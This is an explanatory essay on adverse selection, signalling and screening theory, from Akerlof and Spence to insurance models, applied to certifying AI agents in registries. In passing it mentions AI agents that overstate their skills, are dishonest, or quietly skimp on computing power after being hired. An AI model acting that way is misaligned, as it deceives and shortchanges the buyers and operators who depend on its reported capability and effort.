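# When Separating Good AI Agents from Bad Ones Does Not Improve Outcomes

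## What does it mean to separate good actors from bad, and what counts as a better outcome?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision. It can search, write, buy things and sometimes hire other agents to do part of the work. Some agents do what their operators advertise and others do not, but they look alike from the outside. Buyers, online platforms and AI laboratories therefore spend money and effort on tests, certificates, identity checks and bans to separate trustworthy agents from untrustworthy ones. Economists have studied such sorting since the 1970s, mostly in the markets for used cars, labour and insurance. One of their less intuitive results is that even perfect sorting can leave people worse off in total.

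*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives a typical case. A planning agent reviewing a contract needs help with the indemnification clauses, which settle who must compensate whom if something goes wrong. It finds an agent in a registry and sees that the agent advertises this skill. But that agent runs on a smaller, cheaper model, which writes fluent legal prose but does not reliably keep track of which party indemnifies which. Asking the agent how good it is would not help much, since a poor agent can give the same answer as a good one.

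Trade of this kind has already begun. Andrew Shikiar writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents now book travel, negotiate terms and complete purchases for people, while the other side has no reliable way to confirm who is behind them. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for online identity standards, so he has an interest in the remedy, but the gap he describes is real.

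### Hidden types and the market for lemons

In economic theory, an actor's *type* is a fixed trait, such as honesty or reliability, that the actor knows and others cannot see. This definition fits AI agents imperfectly. Training leaves an agent's goals opaque even to its builders, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing" (Hadfield and Koh, 2025, *An Economy of AI Agents*). The firm that runs the agent may know its type from having watched it fail, or nobody may know it. Conduct can also change after hiring, which economists call moral hazard. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) mentions an agent that skimps on computing power to save costs. Testing agents before hiring is a weak defence against such changes. A fixed hidden type is still the right starting assumption, because it is the case most favourable to sorting.

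George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after American slang for defective cars, gives the standard account of how hidden types affect a market. The simplest version has two levels of quality. Suppose a careful agent produces a contract review worth 100 to the buyer and costs its operator 80 to run, while a careless agent produces one worth 40 and costs 20. Either trade creates a gain of 20. If buyers could tell the agents apart, both types would find work, at different prices.

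Suppose instead that buyers cannot tell careful agents from careless ones, and half the agents are careless. The average review is worth 70, so no buyer will pay more than 70. At that price the operator of a careful agent loses money on every job and withdraws. Buyers realise that only careless agents remain, and the price drops to 40 or less. Only 50 of the 100 agents still trade, and the total gain falls from 2,000 to 1,000. This is called *adverse selection*, in which terms set for the average actor attract the worse types and drive away the better ones.

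Good sellers do not always leave the market. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, says they leave when they value the good at more than its average value to buyers. With 25 careless agents in 100 instead of 50, the average review is worth 85. That covers the careful agents' cost of 80, so all 100 trade. In this example, the careful agents leave once more than one agent in three is careless.

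The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own example. Used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so if buyers have enough money, every car should be sold. But at any price p, owners sell only if their cars are worth less than p to them. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which a buyer values at three quarters of p. Nobody buys at any price, and the lost value averages half a unit per car. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business that never takes place as well as the amount cheats defraud their customers of. This is the best argument for sorting, and nothing later in the theory refutes it.

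*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* predicts that AI agents will also face slower adoption and lower willingness to pay, especially new agents with no public record. Those agents can't build a record if they get no work.

### Signalling, screening and where they lead

There are two ways to separate good actors from bad, depending on which party acts. In *signalling*, the informed party takes a costly action to show its type. For example, the operator of a careful agent might pay for an *attestation*, a signed statement by a third party that the agent passed a stated test. This separates the types only if it costs the bad ones sufficiently more than the good ones. Spence (1973) worked out this condition for education and wages in *Job Market Signaling*.

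In *screening*, the uninformed party sets a test or a menu of offers that leads the other parties to reveal their types. A buyer could let operators choose between a flat fee of 40 per job and a fee of 95 with a penalty of 100 for each job that contains a serious error. If careful agents make a serious error in one job out of twenty, their operators expect to keep 90 per job under the penalty contract, so they choose it. If careless agents do so in six jobs out of ten, their operators expect to keep 35 and choose the flat fee. The buyer can then tell from an operator's choice whether its agent is careful or careless.

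The result is an *equilibrium*, a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone, given what everyone else does and believes. In a *pooling outcome*, all types act alike and others treat them alike, as when no agent has a certificate and all charge the same price. In a *separating outcome*, different types act differently, so buyers can tell them apart. Many real cases are *partly separating*. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents are dishonest, and all the honest agents and 10 of the dishonest ones obtain a certificate. About 1 per cent of certified agents are then dishonest, compared with 5 per cent of all agents. The certificate helps buyers judge which agents are honest, but those who treat it as proof will sometimes be harmed by a dishonest agent.

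"Separating" describes what buyers can infer. It is easy to assume that a separating outcome is also the good one, but neither this term nor the others imply that an outcome is good or bad.

### Welfare, fairness and the buyer's own gain

Outcomes can be measured by *welfare*, or total surplus, which is the sum of gains to everyone affected, less all costs. If a buyer values a careful review at 100 and it costs 80 to produce, the trade adds 20 to welfare whether the price is 81 or 99. The price determines how the buyer and seller split the 20, which is a separate question, though often an important one. A buyer who uses a test mainly to bargain prices down may gain a lot without changing welfare.

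The penalty in the screening contract above does not change total surplus, because the buyer gains exactly what the operator loses. A *deadweight cost* lowers total surplus because nobody receives it. An example is the time or computing power used on a test whose only purpose is to prove something. Theft is partly a transfer too. If a dishonest agent costs its victims 130 and its operator gains 30, total surplus falls by 100. Some readers will not want to count the thief's gain, which is defensible and makes every estimate of harm larger, but the result is no longer a measure of total surplus.

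Fairness and total surplus can conflict whether agents are pooled or sorted. Pooling lets careless agents benefit from the reputation of careful ones, which many people would call unfair even when it wastes nothing. Sorting ends that benefit but may reduce the group's total surplus.

### Why knowing a type can be worth more to one person than to everyone

If buyers in the earlier market, where 25 of the 100 agents are careless, compete until the price equals the average value of 85, each careful agent's operator keeps 5 per job and each careless agent's operator keeps 65. If someone then reveals every agent's type free of charge, prices move to 100 for careful agents and 40 for careless ones, and every operator keeps 20. The operators of the 75 careful agents earn 15 more each, or 1,125 in all. The operators of the 25 careless agents earn 45 less each, also 1,125 in all. The same agents do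 the same 100 jobs, and the total gain is still 2,000.

If the test costs 10 per careful agent, their operators will still pay for it, since it raises what they keep from 5 to 10. Welfare then falls from 2,000 to 1,250 because the tests cost 750 in total. In the market where half the agents are careless, the same test at the same price costs 500 in total but adds 1,000 by bringing 50 careful agents back into work. The test is equally accurate in both markets, but it raises welfare only in the second because only there does it change what anyone does.

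Stiglitz (1975), in *The Theory of "Screening," Education, and the Distribution of Income*, showed that even a perfectly accurate test can leave both groups poorer. Suppose the test costs 18. A careful operator who pays for it keeps 2, down from 5 when nobody took tests, and a careless operator keeps 20, down from 65. No careful operator can afford to stop testing alone, because once testing is the custom, buyers assume an untested agent is careless and offer 40, half of what a careful agent costs to run.

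The general principle comes from Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971): "Information is of value only if it can affect action." Hirshleifer imagined people who hold claims to next year's corn and can only trade them. One person who secretly learns what the harvest will be can make a large profit by trading at the old prices. If everybody learned it at once, prices would shift but everyone would end up with the corn they started with, so the community should pay nothing for the news. If people can also choose what to invest in, public news has social value because it redirects investment, but the private gain from knowing first can still far exceed the benefit to society. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing the fastest horse is worth $5 to society. If several owners each expect to win $90 by betting on their own horse, they will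 pool their money and run the race.

Stiglitz named two ways in which sorting people can benefit society enough to justify its cost. First, it can improve incentives, because pooling acts as a tax on able workers and a subsidy to the rest, which distorts how much each chooses to work. Second, it can improve how people are matched to jobs. If a typist would make the better plumber and the plumber the better typist, finding this out lets them swap jobs and get more typing and plumbing done. The equivalent for AI agents would be assigning contract work to the agent that can follow a contract and easier work to the cheap one.

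It may be hard to tell which situation a market is in. Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, compared several labour markets in which people with more schooling earn more. In one, schooling makes people productive; in another, it only identifies those who already were; and in another, it improves the assignment of people to jobs. Wages and years of schooling look much the same in all of them. To know whether the sorting adds anything, one has to know how the people with schooling would have done without it, or in a different job. Similarly, if certified agents in a registry outperform uncertified ones, that is evidence that the certificate separates types, but it doesn't yet show that anyone is better off as a result.

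### The accounting

The gains and costs fit on one line:

**Net gain = harm avoided + better matching − cost of tests − honest trade lost to errors − harm displaced**

Better matching here includes any improvement in effort or investment that results from the sorting. *Wrongful exclusion* is when an honest actor is refused or removed by mistake, so that honest trade is lost. *Displacement* is when excluded actors continue the same harm elsewhere or under another name.

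In the base example, 950 of 1,000 agents are honest and each creates 10 units of value. The other 50 are dishonest and each destroys 100 units. If nobody checks which agents are honest, the net value is 9,500 − 5,000 = 4,500. If a perfect test is available, every honest agent takes it, the dishonest agents don't because they know they would fail, and buyers refuse any agent that hasn't passed.

| | Value from honest agents | Harm from dishonest agents | Cost of tests | Total |
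|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 9,500 | 5,000 | 0 | 4,500 |
| Perfect test at 3 per honest agent | 9,500 | 0 | 2,850 | 6,650 |
| Perfect test at 6 per honest agent | 9,500 | 0 | 5,700 | 3,800 |

At a cost of 3 per honest agent, the test is well worth having. At 6 it catches the same cheats, but the total is 700 lower than with no test. The break-even cost is the harm avoided divided by the number of honest agents, 5,000 / 950, or about 5.26. An honest operator that keeps most of the 10 its agent creates would still pay 6 rather than lose access to buyers, so a wasteful test may not disappear on its own.

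The result depends heavily on how many agents are dishonest. With 20 dishonest agents in 1,000, the break-even cost falls to about 2.04, so even the test that costs 3 does more harm than good. With 100, an unchecked market would yield −1,000, and buyers who understood this would stay away. The alternative to testing is then no market, which is worth zero, while the test that costs 6 yields 3,600. Sorting is worth most in cases like this one and Akerlof's, where trade would otherwise collapse, and much less where buyers would trade anyway.

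The example favors testing in several ways. It assumes that the test never fails an honest agent or passes a dishonest one, that excluded agents do no harm elsewhere, and that dishonest agents don't take the test in the hope of passing. If all 1,000 agents took it, the break-even cost would be 5. If instead only the honest agents took it, but half of the excluded agents did the same damage elsewhere, the break-even cost would be about 2.63, and a test costing 3 would cost more than it saved.

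## How can a signal that reveals the truth waste more than it is worth?

In the examples so far, a test had a fixed price. But actors who signal have to spend enough to deter imitators, and that amount depends on what imitators would gain by copying the signal. This gain has little to do with what the information is worth to anyone else, so actors can spend more on an accurate signal than the information is worth.

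### Spence's two groups

Spence imagined an employer who cannot tell more able workers from less able ones. Less able workers produce 1 each and more able workers produce 2. Any worker can get an amount y of education, which adds nothing to what they produce. Each unit costs a less able worker 1 and a more able worker 0.5, counting money, time and tedium. The employer pays each worker what it expects that worker to produce.

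Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of education is more able and everyone else is less able. It then pays 2 at or above y* and 1 below it. Buying an amount between zero and y* adds cost without raising pay, so every worker buys either none or exactly y*. A less able worker keeps 2 − y* after buying y* and 1 after buying none, and so buys none if y* is at least 1. (At exactly 1 the two choices are equally good, and economists usually assume that the worker buys none.) A more able worker who buys y* keeps 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. Any threshold from 1 up to but not including 2 therefore separates the groups, and what the workers produce after being hired always confirms the employer's belief.

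Higher thresholds make the more able workers spend more without telling the employer anything extra. These workers spend 0.5 each at a threshold of 1 and 0.95 at a threshold of 1.9. In Spence's example, men and women have the same abilities and costs, and nobody is prejudiced. But the employer can see a worker's sex and may come to expect 1.1 units of education from able men and 1.9 from able women. Both beliefs are self-confirming, so able women spend 0.95 to prove the same ability that able men prove for 0.55.

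Even at the cheapest threshold, separation leaves everyone poorer than no signalling would, including the more able, if fewer than half the workers are less able. Suppose a share q of workers is less able. If nobody buys education, everyone earns the average product, 2 − q. Under separation the less able earn 1, which is always less than 2 − q. The more able keep 1.5 after paying for education, which is less than 2 − q whenever q is below one half.

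| Less able workers in 100 | Total income, no signalling | Total income, cheapest separation | Spent on education |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| 50 | 150 | 125 | 25 |
| 10 | 190 | 145 | 45 |
| 1 | 199 | 149.5 | 49.5 |
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The jump between the last two rows is the oddest feature of the model. If all 100 workers are able, none of them needs to signal. If one is less able, output falls by 1, and the other 99 spend a total of 49.5 to distinguish themselves from that worker. Reaching the threshold must cost a less able worker at least as much as they would gain by imitating the others, and that gain is 1 however few such workers there are. In an agent market that worked this way, each honest operator would pay the same amount for proof until the last dishonest agent had gone, even as dishonest agents became rare.

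A requirement can also persist without separating anybody. Suppose the employer believes that workers below the threshold y* are less able and workers at the threshold are average. Both groups will then buy y* if it is no more than 1 − q. With half the workers less able, everyone might buy 0.5 units and earn 1.5, the same as if nobody had bought any. The employer never meets a worker without the qualification, so it sees no evidence against its belief.

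### What a signal needs in order to work

Education can separate the groups only because each additional unit is less of a burden for more able workers. Economists call this the *single-crossing condition*. For each worker, one can draw a curve through the combinations of education and wage that the worker finds equally good. The less able worker's curve is steeper, because that worker needs a bigger raise to make up for each extra unit of education, so the two workers' curves cross only once.

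Single crossing does not guarantee that a signal will separate the more able from the less able. Spence noted that if schools sold education only in lumps of 1 or 3 units, one unit would not distinguish the more able, and three would cost them 1.5 for a gain of 1. A signal with a ceiling can also fail, as a textbook example in *Signalling* (Rasmusen 2005) shows. Workers produce either 2 or 12, and a single course of education costs 8 divided by the worker's ability. A less able worker would pay 4 to raise their wage from 2 to 12, so the course can't separate the two groups. Both groups may instead take the course and earn the average of 7, because workers fear being taken for less able without it. A pass-or-fail certificate for AI agents could stop working in the same way if the jobs it opened became lucrative enough.

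### Why workers might not stay pooled

If pooling is better for everybody, why would workers ever leave it? Pooling is a possible equilibrium in Spence's model. If the employer thinks that a worker with education is no better than average, education is useless and nobody buys it. This belief can be reasonable. Rasmusen supposes that one worker in a thousand gets free education for reasons unrelated to ability. If the employer never meets any other educated workers, it is right to think that educated workers are average.

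In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), In-Koo Cho and David Kreps nevertheless argued for ruling out some beliefs about unexpected actions. Under their *intuitive criterion*, observers should not attribute an unexpected action to a type that could not gain from it even under the most favorable interpretation.

In the market with 1 less able worker in 100, everyone earns 1.99. An able worker could buy 0.015 units of education at a cost of 0.0075. If this convinces the employer that she is able, her wage rises to 2 and she keeps 1.9925, slightly more than before. A less able worker would pay 0.015 for the same education and keep at most 1.985, less than the original 1.99. The employer should therefore conclude that the worker who buys it is able. An able worker can always make such a move, so the criterion rules out pooling.

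The criterion also rules out the more wasteful forms of separation. If the threshold is 1.9, a worker who buys 1.01 units must be one of the able ones, because a less able worker would end up with at most 0.99 and could have had 1. Only the threshold of 1 survives. Noldeke and van Damme (1990) credit Cho and Kreps with this result. So the criterion selects the least wasteful separating outcome, even when pooling would leave everyone better off.

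A good objection to this argument is that it assumes a less able worker compares the small purchase with a wage of 1.99. If the purchase convinces employers, every able worker will make it, and anyone who doesn't will earn 1. A less able worker would then pay 0.015 to earn 2, so the purchase is not evidence of ability. George Mailath, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite found the logic of some such criteria problematic and proposed another in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (1993). Roughly, their *undefeated equilibrium* excludes an outcome if there is another equilibrium in which some types use a signal that is unused in the first, and all of those types do better. When few workers are less able, this test favours pooling over separation.

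*Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry* (Schmidt and Buell, 2014) reports an experiment in which people made decisions in a setting where a firm knew more than an outside investor. The intuitive criterion predicted their choices poorly, and the undefeated criterion did better. This is one experiment in one business setting, but it is a reason not to treat wasteful separation as inevitable. Spence's model shows that wasteful separation can occur in a market, but not how often it does.

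### Private and social returns

A test can benefit the people who take it and still add nothing to total output, as in the earlier market with 25 careless agents. Stiglitz compared the private and social gains as rates of return. If an able worker produces 2, a less able worker produces 1, and the test costs 0.6, an able worker who would otherwise pass for less able gains 1 by taking it. The worker's net gain is 0.4, a private return of 67 per cent, while society loses the whole 0.6.

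If the test is cheap enough, an able worker will pay for it even if nobody else does, so pooling breaks down without any argument about beliefs. Stiglitz showed that this can repeat down a ranking of many abilities. The most able worker pays to be identified, which lowers the average ability of the rest. The best of those remaining then has a reason to pay, and so on until only the least able are left and everybody knows who they are.

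Stiglitz pointed out that a government can't ban the test and compensate the able workers out of the savings, because without the test it doesn't know who they are. Economists may therefore call the outcome with the test efficient in a narrow sense, meaning that no feasible change would make some people better off and nobody worse off. But total income is still lower, and more unequal, than it would be without the test, so calling a separating outcome "efficient" can mislead anyone who judges outcomes by total surplus.

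### How much of the gain signalling uses up

In Spence's model, an able worker gains 1 from being recognised and must spend at least 0.5 on education to prove their ability. The *waste ratio*, the share of an actor's private gain from recognition that it spends on proving its type, is therefore 50 per cent. Making education twice as costly for everybody would not change the ratio, because half a unit would then be enough to keep the less able out, and the able would still spend 0.5. Reducing the value of recognition to 0.5 would not change it either. The threshold would fall to half a unit at the original prices, and the able would spend 0.25, again half of their gain. The ratio changes only with the relative costs of the two groups. If a unit of education cost the able a quarter of what it cost the less able, the able would spend a quarter of their gain.

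Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, prove that this holds much more generally. In their model, types form a continuous range from zero upwards, so each type has to distinguish itself from others only slightly below it. An actor of type θ takes a visible action a, and observers infer its type from the action. Being seen as type θ is worth sθ^β, where s is the stakes. The action costs D(a)·θ^(−σ), where D(a) is the action's difficulty, which is the same for every type.

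The two exponents are elasticities. If observers think an actor's type is 1 per cent higher, its reward rises by about β per cent. If its type really is 1 per cent higher, the cost of any given action falls by about σ per cent. A high β means that rewards rise steeply with reputation, and a high σ means that the test is much easier for better types.

The proof starts from the fact that in a separating outcome no type gains by copying its neighbour. Suppose type t considers passing for a slightly higher type. Its reward would rise at the rate sβt^(β−1). The action it has to copy is more difficult, and type t bears that extra difficulty multiplied by t^(−σ). For the type to be content where it is, these must balance, so difficulty has to rise along the range of types at the rate sβt^(β+σ−1). Adding this up from zero to θ gives the total difficulty of the action that type θ takes:

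D = s · β/(β + σ) · θ^(β+σ)

Multiplying by θ^(−σ) gives what the action costs this type, s · β/(β + σ) · θ^β. The reward is sθ^β. Dividing the cost by the reward leaves

**Waste ratio = β / (β + σ)**

The share of the gain that signalling uses up is the same for every type. In the standard textbook case, the reward is proportional to the type and the cost is the action divided by the type, so β and σ are both 1 and the share is half. With β = 2 and σ = 1 it is two thirds, and with β = 1 and σ = 3 it is a quarter. The share does not depend on how common each type is, so the sudden jump in Spence's model appears here too.

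Neither the stakes nor the difficulty appears in the formula. Difficulty drops out because an action matters only for the effort it takes and what observers infer from it. If an examiner makes every question harder, candidates answer fewer, observers adjust their expectations, and each type of candidate makes the same effort as before. The stakes drop out because doubling both rewards and difficulty doubles every payoff, which changes nobody's choice. Returning difficulty to its original level doesn't change anyone's effort either, so doubling the stakes alone must leave the ratio unchanged. Frankel and Kartik apply this to college admissions, where some people want shorter and simpler tests to reduce stress and others want harder ones to restore selectivity. Either change might only rescale how much students do and leave the same share wasted.

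Signallers use up the same share of their gain whatever the stakes, but halving the stakes halves the amount everyone spends. Where recognition only moves income from one person to another, as in Spence's model, this reduction is a real saving for society. Making the test harder does not reduce the amount spent.

The result also holds only if better types have the same proportional advantage at every level of difficulty. In one of Frankel and Kartik's examples, the advantage fades as everybody spends more, and higher stakes push the waste ratio from one half towards one. In another, the advantage grows, and higher stakes lower the ratio from one half towards one third. It matters less whether the elasticities are constant. If β is 2 and σ stays between 1 and 3, the waste is between 40 and 67 per cent, however σ varies within that range.

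### Many candidates for one prize

The reward for a good reputation often depends on who else is competing. An operator may gain little from having a good agent if a registry sends all the work to the best one. Frankel and Kartik model this as a tournament in which N candidates signal their types and the one who appears best wins a single prize. More rivals make the reward steeper, because a slightly better reputation now puts a candidate ahead of more people. In the simplest case types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, σ is 1, and the waste ratio is

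(N − 1) / N

Two candidates can expect to spend half the value of the prize between them. Ten candidates competing for a prize worth 1,000 can expect to spend 900 in total. As the number of candidates grows, each one's average spending shrinks towards zero, but total spending approaches the full value of the prize. This holds for other distributions of types too, as long as the candidates differ only in type. For a given number of candidates, more prizes reduce the waste.

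A winner has to spend enough to beat the strongest rival, so the waste ratio equals the expected value of the runner-up as a fraction of the winner's own. With many candidates, the runner-up is nearly always almost as good as the winner, and beating them takes nearly everything the prize is worth. With ten candidates, σ would have to be 9 to bring the waste back to half. A candidate whose type was 1 per cent higher would then have to be able to get the same test result while spending about 9 per cent less, and few exams or benchmarks are likely to favour better candidates that strongly.

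Signalling wastes less when both sides of a market gain from a good match. Frankel and Kartik cite earlier work in which signalling in such two-sided markets uses up only half of the total gain, however large the market. Each side signals to win a better partner, but the partner also benefits from the match, and signalling does not use up that part of the gain.

### When separation is still worth having

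So far we have compared the waste only with the actor's own gain, so a high waste ratio doesn't show that pooling is better for society. In Spence's model, the employer gives everybody the same job whatever it learns about them. Spence accepted that the information has social value if it helps put people in the right jobs, and said that one has to compare signalling with the realistic alternatives.

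Frankel and Kartik make such a comparison in a model where firms hire workers and then decide how much to invest in each one, for example in equipment or training. Investment pays off more with a better worker, so a firm that knows a worker's type can better choose how much to invest. Competition between firms passes all the profit on to workers, so the private and social gains from information are the same. An investment of x in a worker of type θ produces output proportional to θx^γ, with γ between 0 and 1. The worker's value to a firm therefore rises with θ^β, where β = 1/(1 − γ). If γ is one half, β is 2.

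Under pooling, firms invest as if every worker were average, and nobody pays for signals. Under separation, firms invest correctly but workers lose the share β/(β + σ). Writing E for the average over all workers, separation is better when

σ/(β + σ) > (E[θ])^β / E[θ^β]

The left side is the share of the full-information value that remains after the cost of signalling. The right side is the share that firms obtain by treating everybody as average. The more types vary, the more mistakes firms make by treating them alike, which lowers the right side. When types hardly vary, the right side is close to 1 and pooling yields more value. Pooling also yields more as β approaches 1, because investment then hardly depends on type. This is close to Spence's case, where the information does not change what anyone produces.

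A *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of a worker's type follows the usual bell curve, shows how much variation is needed. Call the variance of that logarithm ν². The right side is then exp(−ν²β(β − 1)/2), and separation wins when

ν² > 2 ln(1 + β/σ) / (β(β − 1))

If β and σ are both 2, signalling uses up half the value and pooling keeps exp(−ν²) of it, where ν² is the variance. Pooling therefore beats signalling at a variance of 0.5, where it keeps 61 per cent, but not at a variance of 1, where it keeps 37 per cent. The break-even variance is ln 2, or about 0.69. This is a wide spread, since a worker one standard deviation above the middle has a type more than five times that of a worker one standard deviation below, and is worth about 28 times as much to a firm. With a better test, where σ is 6, signalling uses up only a quarter of the value and the break-even variance falls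 to about 0.29.

A higher β makes signalling more wasteful and information more valuable. In the log-normal case, the value of information rises by more than the waste, so a higher β favours separation. This comparison covers only complete separation and complete pooling. Frankel and Kartik note that outcomes between the two, where some types take the same action, can be less wasteful.

Markets can also do too little sorting. In one of Stiglitz's examples, some workers are good at a skilled job and the others are better at an unskilled one. Suppose half the workers produce 10 in the skilled job and 3 in the unskilled one, while the other half produce nothing in the skilled job and 9 in the unskilled one. A firm that can't tell them apart gives everyone the unskilled job and pays the average of 6. If a test costs 5, a skilled worker who takes it keeps only 5, so nobody takes it. Skilled workers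 earn more untested because the others' output in the unskilled job raises the average wage. But if all the skilled workers took the test, average income after paying for the tests would be 7. A subsidy of 4 per test, funded by a tax of 2 on every worker, would leave each of them with 7.

Stiglitz found the same problem in teams that work best when their members are alike. On an assembly line, for example, sorting workers speeds up the whole line, but one worker who pays to be tested gets almost none of that benefit.

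Spence's workers also have no other jobs to take, which leaves out the problem in Akerlof's market. Suppose 80 per cent of them are less able and the more able could earn 1.4 elsewhere. The pooled wage would be 1.2, so the more able would leave. With signalling they stay, because they keep 1.5. Their work is worth 0.6 more here than elsewhere, but proving their ability uses up 0.5 of that, so separation gains only 0.1 for each more able worker. Signalling can therefore use up most of the benefit even when separation saves trade that would otherwise be lost.

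Types may also not be fixed. In *Job Market Signaling with Human Capital Investment* (Lee and Yoo, 2014), workers first decide whether to invest in their own skills, and those who do find education easier afterwards. Education still adds nothing to output, but if nobody signalled, employers could not tell who had invested, so everyone would earn the same and nobody would invest. A signal that seems wasteful becomes useful because it lets workers earn more by improving their skills. Similarly, an operator might build a more careful AI agent only because buyers will be able to recognise it.

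This argument supports signalling more clearly than it supports separation. If everyone has to take the same moderately difficult course and earns the same wage afterwards, people still have some reason to invest in their skills, because doing so makes the course easier. Lee and Yoo find that such pooling can be better than separation, for instance when the separating signal is so burdensome for skilled workers that fewer people choose to become skilled. Separation does better where a common requirement would give people too little reason to invest.

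Finally, the signal may be productive. Students learn things at school, and an operator that fixes its agent's errors to pass a test has a better agent afterwards. Only the part of the cost that improves nothing is wasted, and how large that part is for real diplomas and certificates is an empirical question. But Spence observed that if education is productive enough relative to its cost, everybody will invest heavily in it, and it may then stop working as a signal.

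## What does insurance show about sorting people by risk?

In insurance, a buyer's hidden type is their chance of making a claim, and the insurer screens buyers by choosing which policies to offer. Low-risk buyers show that they are low-risk by accepting less cover than they want. The cover they give up is the waste from sorting, which is less obvious here than when people sit exams or buy diplomas.

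### How insurers get buyers to reveal their risk

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) gave the standard account in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*. In their model, buyers differ only in how likely they are to suffer a loss, which they know but insurers don't. Insurers compete until they make no profit on average, and each policy fixes both a price and an amount of cover.

Suppose every buyer has wealth of 100 and may lose 64 of it. The chance of loss is 0.25 for low-risk buyers and 0.5 for high-risk ones. Each buyer's utility, or satisfaction, is the square root of their wealth, so losing a unit hurts more than gaining one helps, and buyers will pay to avoid risk. An uninsured low-risk buyer has an average utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. A certain wealth of 81 gives the same utility, so being uninsured is worth 81 to that buyer. Full cover priced at the insurer's average cost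 of 16 leaves the buyer with a certain 84, which is 3 more. For a high-risk buyer, being uninsured is worth 64, and full cover priced at its average cost of 32 leaves 68.

If insurers offered full cover at both prices, high-risk buyers would take the cheap policy, and insurers would collect 16 from people who cost 32. To keep them away, insurers have to make the cheap policy worse, and they do so by cutting the cover. If the policy pays out C and costs 0.25 per unit of cover, high-risk buyers will leave it alone as long as

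½√(100 − 0.25C) + ½√(36 + 0.75C) ≤ √68

The largest C that satisfies this is about 10.5, so low-risk buyers get that much cover against a loss of 64, for a premium of about 2.6. Their position is worth 82.03, which gives them about a third of the benefit of full insurance.

High-risk buyers have 68, the same as they would have if low-risk buyers did not exist. Each low-risk buyer loses almost 2, and nobody gains what they lose. Rothschild and Stiglitz pointed out that if high-risk people admitted their risk, others would gain and they would lose nothing. As with Spence's workers, the loss to each low-risk buyer does not shrink as high-risk buyers become rare. With one high-risk buyer in 100, the other 99 still get cover of only 10.5.

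This kind of sorting also requires insurers to know what other policies a customer has bought. Otherwise a high-risk buyer could buy six of the small policies and cover almost the whole loss for about 16. Rothschild and Stiglitz noted that many real policies are void if the customer holds another, or pay only up to a fixed amount of loss.

### Why the market may have no equilibrium

Insurers could instead sell everyone full cover at the average cost. If a share q of buyers is high-risk, the premium is 16 + 16q and everyone is left with 84 − 16q. High-risk buyers always prefer this to 68. Low-risk buyers prefer it to the separating policies if 84 − 16q is more than 82.03, which means q must be below about 12 per cent. With 10 high-risk buyers in 100, everyone has 82.4, and both types are better off than when insurers separate them.

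Competition breaks up this arrangement. The premium is 17.6, and a rival can offer cover of 54 for 14. That offer is worth 83.4 to low-risk buyers, who switch, but only 80.9 to high-risk buyers, who stay. The rival pays out 13.5 per customer and makes a profit, while the original insurer keeps only the high-risk buyers, who each pay 17.6 and cost 32. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that a rival can make such an offer against any policy that both types buy.

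A new offer can also undercut the separating policies. With the same 10 high-risk buyers in 100, an insurer could offer everybody full cover for 17.8. Both types would prefer it, and the insurer would make money because the average cost is 17.6. Some new offer can therefore upset any set of policies, so the market has no equilibrium. In this example, that happens whenever fewer than about 16.5 per cent of buyers are high-risk. The figure is higher than 12 because low-risk buyers will sometimes accept a pooled policy with partial cover when they would reject one with full cover. If risks vary continuously instead of falling into two groups, an equilibrium never exists.

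Later economists avoided this problem by changing what insurers expect their rivals to do. Charles Wilson assumed that insurers expect rivals to withdraw any policy that starts losing money. The offer of 54 for 14 then fails, because high-risk buyers move to it once the old policy disappears and raise its average cost to 14.85. Under this assumption, pooling can survive with the break-even policy that low-risk buyers like best, which here gives cover of 44 for about 12.1. John Riley instead assumed that insurers expect rivals to add new policies. An insurer that offered everyone full cover for 17.8 would soon lose its low-risk customers to a rival offering slightly less cover, so no insurer makes the offer and the separating policies survive.

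*Perfect Competition in Markets With Adverse Selection* (Azevedo and Gottlieb, 2017) presents a model in which free entry determines which policies are traded and each policy's price just covers its cost. An equilibrium always exists, even when buyers differ in several hidden ways at once. Azevedo and Gottlieb point out that real buyers do differ in several ways, while the models of Spence and of Rothschild and Stiglitz let them differ in only one.

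Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko have since returned to the 1976 model and let buyers and insurers choose what to disclose. They also find that an equilibrium always exists. Everyone buys the pooled policy that low-risk buyers like best, and high-risk buyers top it up to full cover with a second, undisclosed policy priced for their higher risk. So theorists who start from nearly the same market disagree about whether competition sorts people at all. The answer depends on what insurers can see and how they expect rivals to respond, so I would not trust a general claim in either direction.

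### Sorting people without making each group pay its own way

Insurers can separate the two types less wastefully by offering two policies that break even together, although one of them loses money. Hajime Miyazaki, Wilson and Spence each studied this arrangement. Making the high-risk policy more generous leaves high-risk buyers less tempted by the low-risk one, so insurers can add cover to the low-risk policy without attracting high-risk buyers.

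When 10 of every 100 buyers are high-risk, under the menu of this kind that is best for low-risk buyers, high-risk buyers pay 23.1 for full cover instead of 32. The subsidy costs each low-risk buyer about 1 but lets them buy cover of 41 instead of 10.5. The table compares this menu with the other arrangements, expressing each buyer's position as the certain wealth they would find equally good.

| 10 high-risk buyers in 100 | Low-risk buyer | High-risk buyer | Average |
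|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 81.0 | 64.0 | 79.3 |
| Separating policies, no subsidy | 82.0 | 68.0 | 80.6 |
| Cross-subsidised menu | 82.7 | 76.9 | 82.1 |
| Wilson's pooled policy | 82.7 | 77.6 | 82.1 |
| Full cover for all at one price | 82.4 | 82.4 | 82.4 |
| Insurers know each buyer's risk | 84.0 | 68.0 | 82.4 |

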